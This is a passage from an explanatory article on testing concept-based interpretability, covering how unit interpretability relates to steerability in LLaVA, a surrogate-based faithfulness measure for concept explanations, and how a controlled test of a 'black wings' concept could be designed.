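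- **Steerability** measures whether the unit produces that word. The researchers gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, set the unit to a high value, and asked for a one-word description of the image. The score is the similarity in meaning between the answer and the unit's name.

They then counted a unit as high on a measure if it scored above the average.

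| | High steerability | Low steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Low interpretability | 25.03% | 36.26% |

38.7% of units had high interpretability and 43.9% had high steerability. If the two were unrelated, 17.0% of units would be high on both, which is close to the actual 18.8%. How well a unit's name fits its activations therefore barely helps predict what will happen when someone turns the unit up. The pattern was similar for a second image encoder.

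A unit can be interpretable but not steerable if later layers make little use of what it adds, or if several units jointly represent a concept and one alone has little effect. The reverse can happen if a unit activates on a mixture of scenes that no single word describes, but its column in D still pushes LLaVA towards one word.

The steerability test is narrow. A unit for stripes might make LLaVA answer "zebra", which is sensible but not an exact match. The test also uses a blank image and a high setting, which are unlike normal use. The average steerability score was only 0.203 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a unit could count as highly steerable even if its name and the answer were fairly weakly linked.

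To improve both scores, Kulkarni and colleagues kept the best 30,000 units and added a concept layer whose named units were trained to match CLIP's scores for those names.

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original units | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Original units kept | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New named units | 0.323 | 0.219 |

The named units had by far the highest interpretability, but turning them up steered the output less well than turning up the original units that the researchers kept. Turning up a unit named "canine" made LLaVA answer "computer". The kept units had an advantage on steerability because the researchers selected them partly for that score. The named units also had an advantage on interpretability, since one CLIP model supplied their training targets and a larger one graded them. Still, the results suggest that training a unit to recognise a concept is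 much less effective at making it produce that concept when turned up.

### Scoring how well an explanation accounts for the output

Steerability looks at one unit and one word. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, ask instead how well a whole set of concepts accounts for a model's output. They study explanations that researchers add to the last layer of an ordinary network after training. Their method computes the output again from the explanation alone, using a simple stand-in model called a surrogate:

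ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · pᵢₖ

Here, pᵢₖ is how strongly concept k for class i is present in the image, αᵢₖ is the importance the explanation assigns to it, and ŷᵢ is the resulting score for class i. Kumar and Ahuja keep the surrogate linear because it represents the calculation a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.

They compare the surrogate with the model on all classes, using two measures. The first is the average absolute difference in scores. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences in probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both rank the same class first, but the error on the second measure is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

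A test of the measure itself started with a perfect explanation, made from the network's own weights, and replaced parts of it with random numbers. With random importances, the surrogate's top class still matched the model's 97.5% of the time, but the probability error rose from 0 to 0.862. An earlier measure gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score, because it doesn't use the importances. Another earlier measure trains a small network to predict the output from the concepts. The resulting accuracy was 97.6% for completely random concepts and 9.0% for the perfect explanation.

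The researchers applied their own measure to seven existing methods, and the best one had a probability error of 0.195 on photographs of objects. Another method agreed with the model on the top class 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628, so an explanation can match the model's top class and still misrepresent how the model rates the other classes.

Kumar and Ahuja avoid tests that delete concepts, including the top-k suppression used on classifiers, because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and may give the network values outside the range of its training data.

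The score measures how closely an explanation reproduces the model's output, so it can't show whether the concepts are named correctly. In a plain CBM with a linear head, the head is already a linear surrogate, so the error would be zero even if someone shuffled all the concept names. The score would be more useful for a CBM with a side channel. Computing the output from the named concepts alone and comparing it with the full output would show how much those concepts leave unexplained.

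### What a convincing test would combine

A convincing test of the "black wings" concept in a bird classifier would start with pairs of photographs that differ only in wing colour. The concept's activation should rise when the wings turn black and stay about the same when only the tail or the background changes.

To compare this change in the image with an edit, the tester next copies the activation from the repainted photograph into the model's calculation for the original. Suppose repainting raises the activation from 0.2 to 0.9 and the crow score relative to the gull score by 1.5. If the edit alone raises the relative score by 1.4, the unit accounts for nearly all of the effect of black wings. If the edit raises it by only 0.3, most of the effect reaches the output through other concepts or a side channel. Because wing colours exclude each other, the tester should edit all the wing-colour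 activations together.

If repainting the wings doesn't change the unit's activation, the unit fails the test, even if editing it changes the score a lot. The photographs would have to include birds that break the usual patterns, such as crows by the sea, to expose a unit that responds to the background instead of the wings.

The edits also need controls. Edits of the same size to shuffled concepts would show how much of the effect depends on the names. Edits to concepts that are typical of the true class but absent from the photograph would show how much comes from a hint about the answer. The people or models that judge whether a concept is present shouldn't know the right class or be the source of the training labels. In a text generator, the tester would also have to compare the edited output with several runs of the unedited model, which Basu and colleagues didn't do in their study of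 Steerling-8B.

Researchers should report the results for each concept, since a good average can hide many units that fail. The hardest part would be making the photographs. Software that repaints a wing may also alter the feathers around it or the light on the bird, so someone would have to check that only the intended concept had changed.
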